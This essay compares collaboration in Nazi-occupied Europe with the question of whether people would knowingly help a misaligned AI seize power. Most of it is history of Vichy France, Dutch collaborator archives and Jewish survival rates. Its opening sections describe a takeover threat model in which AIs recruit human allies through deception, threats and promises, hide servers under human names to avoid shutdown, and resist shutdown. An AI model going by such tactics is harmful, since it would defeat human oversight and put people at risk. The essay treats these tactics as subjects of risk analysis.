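# Why People Collaborated with Nazi Occupation, and What It Suggests about Siding with a Dominant AI

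## Occupied Europe and the question of who would help an AI

Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expect that an AI system trying to take power from humans would find people willing to help it. Some would be deceived, but others would help knowingly, perhaps out of fear, for pay, or because they thought the AI was going to win. Nobody can study such people because nothing like this has happened. The nearest well-documented case may be occupied Europe. Between 1939 and 1945, Nazi Germany took over most of the continent and ran it with the help of many Europeans who had owed Germany nothing before the war, including cabinet ministers, clerks, policemen, factory owners and volunteers for the SS, the Nazi Party's own armed force. Historians have studied their motives for some eighty years.

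An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. A misaligned system might, for example, conceal what it does or resist shutdown. It need not be conscious to do so. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out against a common misconception, training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system experiences anything.

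An AI is *dominant* when it, or several AIs acting together, holds more power than any human state, or when people widely expect it to. The definition includes expectation because people often pick sides based on a forecast, well before anyone has won. A *knowing ally* is a person who helps an AI while aware that it is an AI acting against human control. This excludes an accountant who pays a shell company's bills without knowing who is behind it. It also excludes a soldier serving a dictator whose AI does exactly what the dictator tells it to, because the soldier still serves a human, though *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats that kind of concentrated power as a danger in its own right.

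### Why an AI might need people

The claim behind the comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, who argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats, and sincere promises to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar case to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, but his precedent was the local peoples who fought beside the Spanish conquistadors against the Aztecs.

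Karnofsky points out that AIs run on servers, and if most of these are in a few known places, people can attack those places or switch them off. AIs acting against humans would therefore want sites that nobody would shut down. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, and the authorities might have trouble noticing because the property would officially belong to people. Karnofsky assumes the AIs are hostile, though, to ask what would follow. His scenario explains how allies would be useful, but it is not evidence that anyone would volunteer.

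He may also have understated how much physical work would remain. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether several hundred million capable workers would need to do only desk and online tasks. Research results have to become products before they are worth much, and that takes more than computer work.

This dependence might not last. In a bargaining model, Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, represents the AI's independence from humans as a number, θ. If people no longer receive enough resources to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI keeps only the fraction θ of its productivity, from nothing at θ = 0 to all of it at θ = 1. The dependence would end with AI that can do every job people do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. Mohseni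 assumes rather than derives that θ rises as AI becomes more capable, and allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. If the assumption is right, an AI could need human helpers urgently at one stage and not at all later.

A small market in errands for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) already exists. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let agents hire people for physical jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, citing Wired, reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. One agent that was helping to run a convention had paid a person to deliver beer. The Decoder suspected a joke in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, and the reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026)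 earned nothing. The market looks thin, and delivering beer for a program does not mean taking its side, but an AI would not need anyone's loyalty to get a small job done.

Nobody knows how many people would go further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a person might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. Some people who grow attached to AI systems may also want to lift the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could gain public support by taking on human traits and cultivating emotional attachment. These are reasonable guesses about motive, but nobody has seen them at work in a real struggle for power like the one in which people in occupied Europe made their choices.

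### The occupation, 1939 to 1945

Germany invaded Poland in September 1939 and, with the Soviet Union attacking from the east, destroyed the Polish state in about five weeks. On 9 April 1940 German troops entered Denmark, whose government gave in within hours, and Norway, which fought on for two months. On 10 May they attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The Dutch army surrendered after five days and the Belgian army after eighteen. France, which had held out for four years in the First World War, asked for terms in less than six weeks and signed an armistice on 22 June. Yugoslavia and mainland Greece fell in April 1941, and in June Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

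About 180 million non-Germans lived under some form of German occupation by the end of 1941, according to the historian Gerhard Hirschfeld in *Hitler's War Aims*. The historian Tatjana Tönsmeyer (2023), in *Occupied Societies*, gives about 235 million, but her figure covers the whole war.

To someone in Amsterdam or Lyon in the summer of 1940, Germany seemed to have nearly won the war. Britain was the only major power still fighting it, the United States was neutral, and the Soviet Union had a pact with Germany. That impression took more than two years to fade. In December 1941 the Red Army pushed the Germans back from Moscow and the United States entered the war, but German armies advanced again the following summer. The war turned against Germany over the winter of 1942–43. British forces won at El Alamein in Egypt, Allied troops landed in French North Africa, and the German Sixth Army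 surrendered at Stalingrad. By the autumn of 1943 the Allies were in Italy, and Italy had changed sides.

The occupation grew harsher after the attack on the Soviet Union, according to an article on collaboration in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. Germany demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its partners, and resistance movements grew despite heavy repression. The established elites, who had been ready to cooperate, began to hold back or cooperate less effectively. Convinced supporters of Nazism gradually replaced them while Germany's chances in the war were getting worse. Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's fascist party, became minister president in February 1942, and from December 1943, under German pressure, leaders of the French pro-Nazi movements entered the government in France.

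The German occupation ended at different times across Europe. Allied armies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944 and reached Paris in August and Brussels in early September. They freed the southern Netherlands that autumn, but the big cities in the west of the country remained occupied until May 1945, as did Denmark and most of Norway. In Poland, the Red Army replaced the Germans between the summer of 1944 and the first months of 1945. By Tönsmeyer's figures, the war in Europe had killed an estimated 36.5 million people by the time Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. At least 19 million of them were civilians, including the six million Jews whom Germany and its helpers murdered. According to EHNE, a crime on that scale would not have been possible without the assistance of governments and individuals across Europe.

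### Forms of German rule

Germany never settled on one way of governing the territory it occupied. Hirschfeld attributes much of the disorder to Hitler's indifference to administration and his habit of deciding things as they came up. Germany's reasons for occupying each country also mattered. The historian Hagen Fleischer separates countries that Germany conquered to further its wider ambitions, such as France and the Soviet Union, from those it took mainly for military reasons, such as Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. Hirschfeld accepts this scheme with reservations.

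Almost everywhere, though, Germany needed local help. Hitler hoped to control Russia as Britain controlled India, where he reckoned that fewer than 250,000 men ruled 400 million people. The German war effort relied on supplies from the occupied countries, and EHNE calls their cooperation indispensable. Germany had little interest in handing power to local extremists as long as the old political and administrative elites kept order and delivered what it needed.

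The lightest form was in Denmark, where German troops occupied the country but let the king, cabinet, parliament, courts and police keep working. Germany dealt with them largely through diplomats. In exchange, the cabinet steered trade towards Germany, restricted what the press could print and, in 1941, had Danish communists arrested, though it refused to pass laws against Danish Jews. The arrangement broke down in August 1943, when Germany responded to strikes and sabotage with demands that the cabinet refused. From then on, senior civil servants ran the ministries.

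France was defeated but still had its own government. In July 1940 the French parliament gave full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, who set up an authoritarian regime in Vichy. The German army occupied the north and the Atlantic coast. Vichy governed the unoccupied south, and its officials also ran the civil administration in the occupied zone, where German orders came first. Pétain's ministers were never simply agents of the occupier, because they had their own plans for remaking France and the defeat allowed them to carry them out. German troops moved into most of the south in November 1942, after the Allied landings in North Africa, and the regime continued with less bargaining power.

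In Norway and the Netherlands, the monarch and the ministers escaped to London. Hitler appointed a German civilian, called a Reich commissioner, to govern each country: Josef Terboven in Norway and Arthur Seyss-Inquart in the Netherlands. The ordinary civil service kept working under them. Each country also had a fascist party that hoped to rule. The Norwegian party's leader, Vidkun Quisling, whose surname came to mean "traitor", declared himself head of government on the day of the invasion. The Germans dropped him within a week and didn't make him minister president until almost two years later. Anton Mussert, who led the Dutch party, never got to form a government. Hirschfeld finds that Hitler mistrusted such men, refused them any real partnership, and used their parties to run and exploit their countries.

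Belgium came under a military administration, headed by General Alexander von Falkenhausen for most of the occupation. The Belgian government had gone into exile, but the top civil servants of each ministry, the secretaries-general, stayed and formed a committee that ran the country's daily business. The Germans got tasks done far more efficiently by passing them to this committee than they could have by force. *The German Occupation of Belgium 1940-1944* (1993) compares this military government with the civilian, party-run one in the Netherlands. Hirschfeld disputes historians' earlier view that soldiers ruled more mildly than party men, though he allows that it may hold for Belgium and parts of northern Europe in the first phase.

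Germany had no political partner in Poland because it did not want one. It annexed the western provinces and put much of the remaining territory under a German governor, Hans Frank. Hitler and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, said they wanted to reduce the Poles to a semi-literate workforce for the German economy. The occupiers drove roughly a million Poles and Jews out of the annexed provinces, killing many on the way. Although Germany offered the Poles nothing as a nation, it still got some of them to work for it, including village heads and a Polish police force under German command.

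### What the comparison is for

These differences make the occupation useful for thinking about AI. The same occupier offered different things in different places, and people's choices varied accordingly. A Danish minister could cooperate to keep his ministry running, which was not an option in Poland, where there were no ministries to keep. A follower of Mussert could hope for office under the Germans because they let his party exist. Circumstances also changed over time. A Dutch official who thought the war was over in July 1940 had reason to reconsider by the autumn of 1943. Tönsmeyer stresses that people often could no longer foresee the consequences of their behaviour, which is a reason not to infer their motives from the outcome in 1945.

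For each motive, one can ask what had to be true for it to move people, and whether the same would be true of a dominant AI. If officials stayed in their jobs because the occupier kept the existing administration, the question is whether an AI would have any reason to keep it too. If people joined what looked like the winning side, it matters whether an AI's rise would be as obvious as German troops in Paris. The answers may well differ between motives. The two cases could also differ in how the dominant power's need for people changes over time. Germany's demand for foreign labour and supplies rose as the war went on, while on Mohseni's assumption an AI's dependence on people falls as it grows stronger.

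Rates of collaboration in occupied Europe, such as the share of Dutch people who joined Mussert's party, cannot be used to estimate what share of humanity would side with an AI. Occupied Europe was one episode with one occupier, and the occupier was human. Any such estimate would also need the chance that a misaligned AI seeks power in the first place. Figures from the 1940s have no bearing on that chance, and the evidence about it is poor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, or that it poses none.

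## What counts as collaboration, and how motives are known

Comparing collaborators' motives requires first deciding who counts as a collaborator, and *collaboration* is an awkward word for the purpose. Before the war, it mostly meant working together on literary, scientific or administrative projects in French and English, according to the political scientist P. E. Digeser in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions* (2021). It had little to do with treason, though it already had a few hostile uses. Italians in the 1910s and 1920s called a socialist willing to work with the liberals a *collaborazionista*, and left-wing writers elsewhere attacked "class collaboration" between workers and employers.

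The Franco-German armistice of June 1940 used "collaborate" in its ordinary sense when it required French officials to collaborate correctly with the German military authorities. Within weeks, some French politicians were using the word more favorably. The jurist Gaston Bergery told parliament in July that collaboration with Germany was better than moving the government to England. The foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, wrote in a confidential memorandum that a lasting collaboration could help create a new Europe.

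Pétain then made collaboration public policy. He met Hitler at Montoire, in central France, on 24 October 1940 and explained the meeting on the radio on 30 October. In the English version printed the next day by a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian (*People Thanked*, 1940), Pétain says that he met Hitler freely and accepted the principle of collaboration to preserve French unity within a new European order. How it would work was to be announced later. Klaus Kellmann's *Dimensionen der Mittäterschaft* (2019), a German survey of collaboration across Europe, quotes a further passage in which Pétain calls this his personal policy and says that he alone will answer for it to history.

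The Germans had no such partnership in mind. Their ambassador in Paris, Otto Abetz, reported that Hitler found the word *Kollaboration* hard to pronounce. Hermann Göring, one of the regime's most powerful men, said in August 1942 that he would speak of collaboration once the French were willingly handing over goods until they had nothing left. The origin of the idea is also in dispute. In *Marshal Petain's Address to the French People*, from August 1941, Pétain said that Hitler had offered him collaboration, but the Vichy historian Robert Paxton concluded that France had proposed it and Hitler had turned it down.

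In December 1940 Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, answered Pétain by calling collaboration "nothing less than the utilization of France for the war". In June 1943 a newspaper in Algiers reported the killing of "notorious collaborators" in Poitiers without explaining the term. By 1945 "collaborator" was a standard accusation in both French and English.

### Definitions

The word has implied an accusation ever since. Digeser compares it to *massacre*, which also condemns what it describes. Nearly every postwar court came up with its own definition, and Kellmann doubts that anyone will ever find a satisfactory one.

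The classic starting point is Stanley Hoffmann's 1968 distinction between state collaboration and collaborationism, which EHNE summarises. In *state collaboration*, a government cooperates for reasons of state, such as keeping order and keeping the economy going, which the occupier also wants. This is involuntary when the government gives way because it sees no alternative, and voluntary when it tries to use the situation for its own ends. In *collaborationism*, individuals choose to support the occupier because they share its ideology. Pétain's ministers belong mostly under state collaboration, and the leaders of the pro-Nazi parties in Paris under collaborationism.

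This leaves out most of the population. The historian Philippe Burrin thought it wrong to speak of collaboration when ordinary people were only trying to get through the occupation. They had a confused picture of the occupier, could not know the future, disagreed about the national interest, and had to find food. Burrin preferred to call their behaviour *accommodation*, meaning that they adjusted to the occupier's presence to go on living and working, without supporting its aims. He kept *collaboration* for a political outlook that sought an understanding with Germany.

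The Swiss writer Werner Rings drew the circle much wider. In *Life with the Enemy* (1982), he separated four types by a person's attitude to the occupier:

- *Neutral* collaborators accept that life must go on and work for the occupier, directly or indirectly, without sharing its principles.
- *Conditional* collaborators share some of the occupier's aims and cooperate up to a point.
- *Tactical* collaborators are hostile to the occupier but cooperate in order to protect people or to prepare for liberation.
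- *Unconditional* collaborators endorse the occupier's principles and want it to win.

Rings would call a railway clerk who kept selling tickets a neutral collaborator, while Burrin would say the clerk had accommodated himself. Any claim about how many people collaborated therefore depends heavily on whose definition one uses. Under Rings's definition, most working adults in occupied Europe might count as collaborators.

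The historian Fabian Lemmes (2008) takes a middle position in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*. He defines collaboration as cooperation with the occupying power that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond merely seeking a way to live alongside it. By this definition, cooperation counts as collaboration if the person had some choice and did more than daily life under occupation required.

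Lemmes also warns that Hoffmann's distinction is not clear-cut, because state collaboration and collaborationism influenced each other. He gives armed collaboration as an example. The Vichy government set up the Milice, a paramilitary force, in January 1943 to fight the resistance, so it was an instrument of the state. But its leader, Joseph Darnand, took an oath to Hitler as an SS officer that summer, and many of his men were committed fascists. Patriotism does not separate the two groups either, since many of the most extreme collaborationists also believed they were acting as patriots.

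For a study of motives, Lemmes's definition has the advantage of leaving the motive open. Hoffmann's term "collaborationism" covers only people who acted out of conviction, so finding that collaborationists had this motive would just restate the definition.

### Act, motive and effect

Much of the confusion comes from using "collaboration" to mean what a person did, why they did it, or what difference it made. These definitions differ in which of the three they use to sort people. Rings sorted mainly by motive. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk, who distinguished harmful from useful collaboration, sorted by effect. The political scientist John Hickman sorted by act, defining collaboration as voluntarily accepting public office in a government the occupier has set up.

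The three can vary independently. Kellmann mentions housewives who washed German soldiers' laundry to earn a few extra francs or zlotys, and also people who betrayed resistance fighters for pay. Both groups acted for money, but the betrayed resistance fighters died. Two men might also join the same party in the same week, one because he believed in it and the other to keep his job.

Good effects are also poor evidence of good intentions. Some officials who worked with Germany slowed the deportation of Jews, sometimes out of concern for the victims. But Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment* points out that other officials were just unenthusiastic or sloppy. Leaders of nominally sovereign countries could also suffer politically for deporting their own citizens at Germany's request, and a collaborator who deported local Jews lost the chance to exploit them.

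People could be accused of collaboration without being accused of any act that helped the enemy. When French crowds shaved women's heads for collaboration, the charge in at least half of the cases was a relationship with a German. In some of these cases, the two had met only at work or in a group. Digeser argues that people reasoned backwards from the fact that helping the enemy harms the community, and began to see whatever seemed to harm the community as help for the enemy. The Soviet Union went further and deported the entire Crimean Tatar people. In 1967 it admitted that it had groundlessly blamed all of them for the active collaboration of some.

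### Hard cases

The Hague Regulations of 1907, the international rules on occupation, allowed local institutions to cooperate with an occupier to keep food, transport and schools running. Kellmann concludes that butchers and bakers were not collaborators just because they did their jobs. By Lemmes's tests, neither is a farmer who delivers a compulsory grain quota, though his grain may feed German soldiers. But a farmer who holds back food from the town market because the Germans pay more has a choice and is doing more than he needs to. The effect on the German army could be the same in both cases, and the second farmer may have no interest in politics.

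An official who stays at his post to limit the harm is harder to classify, because his motive may be admirable while his work keeps the occupation going. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin regard collaborators as people who follow a wrongdoer's plan and adjust their actions to it, whether or not they like it. Digeser thinks that on this account French administrators who followed German orders and kept the electricity on in Paris would probably count, and most of the women whose heads were shaved would not. Hoffmann would see the administrators as serving a form of state collaboration. Rings would need to know their attitude before classifying them.

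The official can also become a collaborator without noticing. If registering vehicles was not collaboration, then registering their owners might not be, and each new order looks like a small addition to the last. An official in 1941 could not ask a court where collaboration began. The occupier benefits from this vagueness because it can present almost any request as an ordinary duty, like reporting a crime. Resistance movements have the opposite interest and may treat anything short of resistance as collaboration.

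Members of the Jewish councils, which the Germans forced Jewish communities to form, do not meet Lemmes's first test for collaboration if they carried out orders under threat of death. Hoffmann's category of state collaboration also fits them poorly, because it assumes that occupier and occupied share interests, such as public order, whereas Germany intended to murder the Jews. Some of the councils' work did help the Germans, but calling it collaboration implies a choice that the members may never have had.

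An official who carries out German orders and also passes information to the resistance is hard to classify. Rings could call him a tactical collaborator, but the label doesn't resolve the difficulty. Digeser asks whether such a man is collaborating, collaborating with an excuse, or on the borderline. The difficulty mostly disappears if one classifies acts instead of people. A policeman who helps with an arrest in the morning and warns another family in the afternoon has both collaborated and resisted. His motive remains uncertain. He may have cooperated all along to protect the resistance, or he may have started helping it in 1944 because he wanted friends on the winning side.

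### The Dutch archive

Historians often turn to the records of postwar investigations to answer such questions about real people. One of the largest collections is the Dutch Centraal Archief Bijzondere Rechtspleging (CABR), the central archive of the special courts for suspected collaborators. It has more than 30 million pages on 425,000 suspects, according to the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant's *Was mijn opa fout in de oorlog?* Only about 66,000 of them appeared before the special tribunals, so having a file does not mean that a person was convicted. The files usually contain the accusation and the evidence investigators gathered, including statements from suspects and witnesses. They can also name the victims whom a suspect reported to the Germans.

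The restrictions on public access were to end on 1 January 2025, and the National Archives planned to put the files online with full-text search. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the responsible minister a formal warning about the roughly 485,000 files (*Formele waarschuwing CABR*, 2024). Online search would break European privacy law because the files contain personal data about living people, according to a notice in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025). The government extended the restrictions by a year, then by another year.

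Most of the suspects are dead, so privacy law does not protect them. The argument over online access is mainly about other people in the files, such as suspects' children, witnesses and victims. Critics feared that readers would mistake victims named in an archive of collaborators for perpetrators, according to *Kabinet wil oorlogsarchief snel digitaal voor iedereen openen*, a news agency report in Welingelichte Kringen. Supporters answer that many elderly people are still trying to find out what happened to their relatives.

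The archive did open in a limited way. Since July 2025, researchers, journalists and relatives with a research question have been able to read files by appointment at the National Archives in The Hague. Eleven regional archives began offering the digitised part in February 2026. In 2025, 11,274 people reserved documents, more than five times as many as the year before, according to *Ministerraad akkoord* in Blik op nieuws. The government also proposed a law that would let the minister allow archives on war and genocide to be published online, and the lower house was due to vote on it on 22 September 2026. The archival scholar Charles Jeurgens told Max Hell, in *Amendment to the Archives Act does not make government archives immune to privacy legislation*, that files on living suspects would stay offline even under the new law.

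### Evidence of motive

Readers of a file may be disappointed by how little it reveals about motive. The historian Jan Julia Zurné of Radboud University analysed more than a thousand postwar interrogations, most of them conducted by experienced police officers. Annemarie Haverkamp (2026) writes in *Was opa fout in de oorlog?* that the reports leave out the questions, so a reader cannot tell whether the officer was leading the suspect. Without the questions, the answers can look like a spontaneous confession in oddly formal language. A report might record that a man kept a forbidden radio, but not why he joined the NSB, Mussert's party, or whether he believed in National Socialism.

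Many suspects who explained themselves were facing a long prison sentence. Zurné told Teun Willemse (2026), in *In het CABR kom je niet te weten hoe fout je opa was*, that some researchers had been too trusting of such statements. An interrogation report cannot establish that someone took the wrong side because he was poor and felt trapped. Witnesses also had reasons to lie. Courts acquitted some suspects whose neighbours had denounced them out of revenge, according to Omroep Brabant's *Stormloop op oorlogsdossiers BHIC Den Bosch*.

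Pétain's explanation of his collaboration changed with what he needed his audience to believe. In 1940 he told the French public that he had met Hitler freely and under no pressure. At his trial in 1945 he said that he had struggled against the enemy's demands "every day, a dagger at my throat".

Party files avoid this distortion because the party compiled them before the trials. A membership card can give a member's age, occupation and date of joining. If many civil servants joined just after a rule began to favour party members, career advancement is a plausible motive. But applicants had as much reason to exaggerate their enthusiasm as defendants later had to deny it. A joining date in the summer of 1940 also doesn't show whether a man joined because Germany seemed to have won or because he had sympathised for years and now felt safe enough to say so.

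Zurné advises people to look beyond the archive to diaries and family stories. A great advantage of a diary from 1941 is that its writer did not know how the war would end. But relatively few people kept diaries, and those who did may not have been typical. Letters were written for others to read, so a volunteer writing home from the Eastern Front had to consider the military censor as well as his parents, and might have sounded more confident than he was.

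Historians who interview former collaborators later can ask the questions that the police left out. But by then the former collaborator knows that Germany lost and what it did to the Jews, and he may have told his story to his children many times. Even he finds it hard to separate memory from self-defence. The people who agree to talk may also differ from those who refuse, and the longer historians wait, the more of their witnesses were very young during the war.

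Since every kind of statement has these weaknesses, what people did is often better evidence of their motives, especially when nobody had demanded it. Paxton's history of Vichy describes many proposals the French government made to the Germans, including an offer to round up foreign Jews, which are hard to reconcile with Pétain's claim that he governed with a dagger at his throat. For ordinary party members, it helps to see how they behaved once circumstances changed. A man who left after the German defeat at Stalingrad had probably not joined from conviction alone. One who stayed until 1945 may have been a believer, or he may have thought it was too late to get out.

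## State collaboration and the claim to have shielded the population

After the war, the leaders of Vichy France told the courts that they had stayed in office to protect the French people from the Germans. That account does not fit well with what they asked Germany for between 1940 and 1942, when most of them expected Germany to win and had no reason to prepare a legal defence.

### What Vichy wanted from Germany

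Claudia Prinz's *Vor und nach Paxton* (2007), a look back at Robert Paxton's 1972 book *Vichy France*, describes two aims that came to depend on each other. Abroad, Vichy's leaders hoped that working with Germany would earn France a good position in a postwar Europe run by Germany. At home, an authoritarian minority despised the parliamentary republic and wanted what it called the National Revolution to turn France into a hierarchical society that excluded foreigners, Jews, communists and Freemasons. These men chose to attempt this during an enemy occupation, so they needed the occupier's cooperation and had to keep making concessions to get it.

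They also wanted lighter armistice terms, such as lower occupation payments and the return of prisoners of war. In May 1941 Admiral François Darlan, who then headed the government, let German aircraft use airfields in French-ruled Syria and offered Germany the use of ports in Tunisia and West Africa in return for political concessions. The Germans used the airfields, but the wider bargain failed. According to the historian Laurent Joly's *Anatomy of a historical falsification* (2023), Pierre Laval, who took over in April 1942, still hoped that summer that his diplomacy would let France overtake Italy as the second power in a German Europe.

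Paxton bases his claim that France proposed collaboration and Hitler rejected it on German records that the Allies had captured. He relied heavily on these records because the Vichy government's archives were still closed to scholars when he began his research in 1960. In *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*, a 2021 interview with Jason Dawsey, he said that the Germans of 1940 were obsessed with military security and with taking booty from France. At first they showed little interest in how Vichy ran the country's internal affairs.

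Vichy's first anti-Jewish laws, in October 1940, excluded Jews from public service and several professions. Paxton found that Germany had not imposed them. At that point the Germans wanted to use France as a dumping ground for German Jews and had no plan to make it as hostile to Jews as Germany was. They began expelling some German Jews into France that month. Vichy protested angrily and the Germans stopped, so the government could evidently refuse a German demand when it cared enough.

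Later historians have confirmed most of Paxton's account, but Prinz thinks he overlooked how much pressure the Germans applied. Newer research tries to follow both the French and the German sides. Vichy was never negotiating freely, because France had lost the war and well over a million of its soldiers were in German camps. But pressure alone cannot explain why Vichy made offers that the Germans had not asked for.

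### The argument for a shield

The defence used the image of the shield at the trials of both Pétain and Laval in 1945, according to John Horne's 2014 lecture *The Paxton Revolution*. Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy* (1954) then brought it into popular history. Jacobin's *How France's Vichy Regime Became Hitler's Willing Collaborators* (2020) summarises Aron as casting Pétain as France's shield and de Gaulle as its sword, both necessary. Aron's book had sold 53,000 hardback copies in France by 1981 and far more in paperback. In a 1966 poll, 51 percent of respondents said that Pétain had done some good and 17 percent that he had done some harm.

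Aron relied mainly on transcripts of the postwar trials, in which Vichy officials were trying to save themselves. He had no access to the full German archives and, Paxton believes, probably did not read German. The standard history of the regime was therefore based largely on what its leaders had said in their own defence.

That makes the argument suspect, but it could still be right. In its strongest form, it has three premises:

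1. If Vichy had not cooperated, Germany would have ruled all of France directly.
2. Direct German rule would have been worse for the population.
3. The harm that Vichy's concessions did was smaller than the harm they prevented.

If all three premises are true, Vichy was the lesser evil. But the premises are about effects, so even a successful shield argument would not show that Pétain or Laval collaborated in order to shield anyone.

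### Would Germany have taken over?

Germany could rule directly, as it did in Poland and the Netherlands, and it was willing to take control of a partner that tried to leave. German troops occupied Hungary in March 1944 after its leaders looked for a way out of the war. A French government that had broken completely with Germany in 1941 could have expected something similar.

Vichy's ministers, however, mostly faced particular demands rather than a choice between total cooperation and a total break, and refusing one demand did not necessarily bring the regime down. In August 1943 Laval refused Germany's demand to strip tens of thousands of recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship so that it could deport them. The Germans did not retaliate, even though by then their troops had occupied the south and Vichy had lost its empire, its fleet and its small army.

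Jean-Marc Berlière, a historian of the French police, defends a version of the shield argument. He attributes German restraint in 1943 to Germany caring more about the French war economy and the safety of its troops than about deporting Jews from France. Joly answers that this was even truer in the summer of 1942, when Vichy had far more to bargain with. It is hard to see how Berlière could accept the explanation for 1943 and reject it for 1942.

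Even under direct rule, the Germans would have needed French officials, just as they needed the Belgian secretaries-general, but on a larger scale. The first premise is plausible if applied to a complete break with Germany, but it is a much weaker excuse for any single concession.

### Comparing survival rates

Almost everyone who defends the second premise points to how many Jews survived in France. In the conference lecture *Swords or Shields?*, the political scientist Ethan Hollander (2011) compares every country under German influence. These are his figures for four occupied countries in western and northern Europe.

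| Country | Main form of rule | Jews before the deportations | Deported or killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Own government until August 1943 | 7,851 | 477 | 6.1% |
| France | Own government, with German military rule in the north | 310,000 | 79,721 | 25.7% |
| Belgium | German military administration | 65,696 | 34,801 | 53.0% |
| Netherlands | German civilian administration | 159,806 | 107,000 | 67.0% |

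Other counts differ a little, but the order of the countries stays the same. The historian Jacques Semelin, in *The Survival of the Jews in France*, puts the share of Jews who died at 45 percent in Belgium and 80 percent in the Netherlands. An interview with him published by the Brussels association Mémoire d'Auschwitz gives 75 percent for the Netherlands. Hollander counts everyone the Germans deported, including those who came back, and uses the broadest definition of who was Jewish, which makes the starting population larger.

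Hollander explains the pattern as a result of bargaining. Where Germans governed directly, no local government could obstruct them. Where they governed through local leaders, they didn't have to police and administer the country themselves, but they had to keep those leaders cooperative. A government that delivered supplies and kept order could therefore stall on deporting Jews. The Germans disliked this, but they usually would not give up a reliable partner over it.

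His theory also explains results that antisemitism alone does not predict. The Netherlands, which he considers perhaps the least antisemitic country in Europe, lost most of its Jews, while countries with openly antisemitic governments lost smaller shares. Hungary may be his best case, because it allows a comparison within one country. By his count, 7.6 percent of Hungary's Jews had been victims before the German takeover in March 1944, and 81.1 percent of those remaining became victims after it. However, the takeover did not fully replace local rule with German rule, since Hungarian gendarmes did most of the rounding up in 1944, under a new government that Germany had approved.

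The French figure is much harder to credit to Vichy. France is large and has many places to hide, and Michael Marrus and Paxton say in the *Preface for Vichy France and the Jews* that these places and rescuers saved many people. For a time Jews could also find refuge in the Italian occupation zone east of the Rhône. The timing of the deportations and the power of the SS also differed between countries. Hollander accepts that such factors matter but argues that none explains the whole pattern. Marrus and Paxton have been more doubtful that anything could, writing that generalisations "break apart on the stubborn particularity" of each case.

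The sociologist Helen Fein (2014) noted in the New York Review of Books that her 1979 study had already compared rescue efforts by occupation zone, date of deportation and prewar antisemitism. According to Hollander, she found that losses rose with prewar antisemitism and with the strength of SS control over a country in 1941. There is therefore at least one serious alternative to Hollander's own explanation, and the two are difficult to separate with fewer than twenty countries to compare.

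The national average also combines groups with very different survival rates. According to Joly, slightly under 85 percent of French Jews survived, but only about 60 percent of the foreign Jews in France. The death rate among foreign Jews was therefore around 40 percent, not far below the overall rate in Belgium, where the great majority of Jews were foreigners. The Germans in Belgium also put off deporting the few Jews who were citizens until September 1943, so an occupier could spare citizens for a while without a leader like Pétain asking for it. Part of the gap between the two countries may reflect the larger share of citizens among the Jews of France.

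The timing of deportations from France also weighs against the shield argument. Germany deported 36,000 Jews between 17 July and 11 November 1942, almost half of the total for the whole occupation. Vichy still had its unoccupied zone, its empire and its fleet during those four months. If its sovereignty had protected people, the worst period should have come after it lost them. The comparison with later months is imperfect, because by 1943 many Jews had gone into hiding and the public had turned against the arrests. But we cannot observe what would have happened without Vichy, and survival rates from other countries are a poor guide to it.

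### The bargain of July 1942

The third premise, that Vichy gave up less than it saved, depends above all on one meeting. On 2 July 1942 René Bousquet, the head of the Vichy police, met the commanders of the German police in France, who wanted French police to arrest Jews on a large scale. According to the German minutes, Bousquet did not object to the arrests themselves but found it awkward for French police to carry them out in the occupied zone. Helmut Knochen, an SS colonel, warned him that Hitler would be displeased by obstruction. Bousquet then said that French Jews could not be arrested for the moment because Pétain had intervened, but he offered to have as many foreign Jews arrested, throughout the country, as the Germans wished.

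Berlière and two co-authors argued in a 2023 book that this was a trade, in which Vichy handed over foreign Jews to protect French ones. Joly disputes this in a long article attacking the book. According to his reading of the minutes, the Germans had not yet agreed to give the French police more independence and were using the prospect of it as bait. They were also open about sparing French Jews only temporarily. Joly thinks Vichy gave in so readily because it wanted to be rid of foreign Jews anyway. Vichy could have appealed to the Hague rules on occupation and to the armistice, which gave Germany no right to demand women and children, and at least played for time.

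The ministers' statements that week support him, because they don't sound like those of men reluctantly sacrificing some people to save others. On 3 July Laval told the cabinet that no decision had been taken. He called the foreign Jews "trash" that the Germans themselves had sent to France, and Pétain said that the public would understand the distinction between them and French Jews. The next day Bousquet told Knochen that Laval and Pétain agreed to the removal of all stateless Jews in the two zones as a first step.

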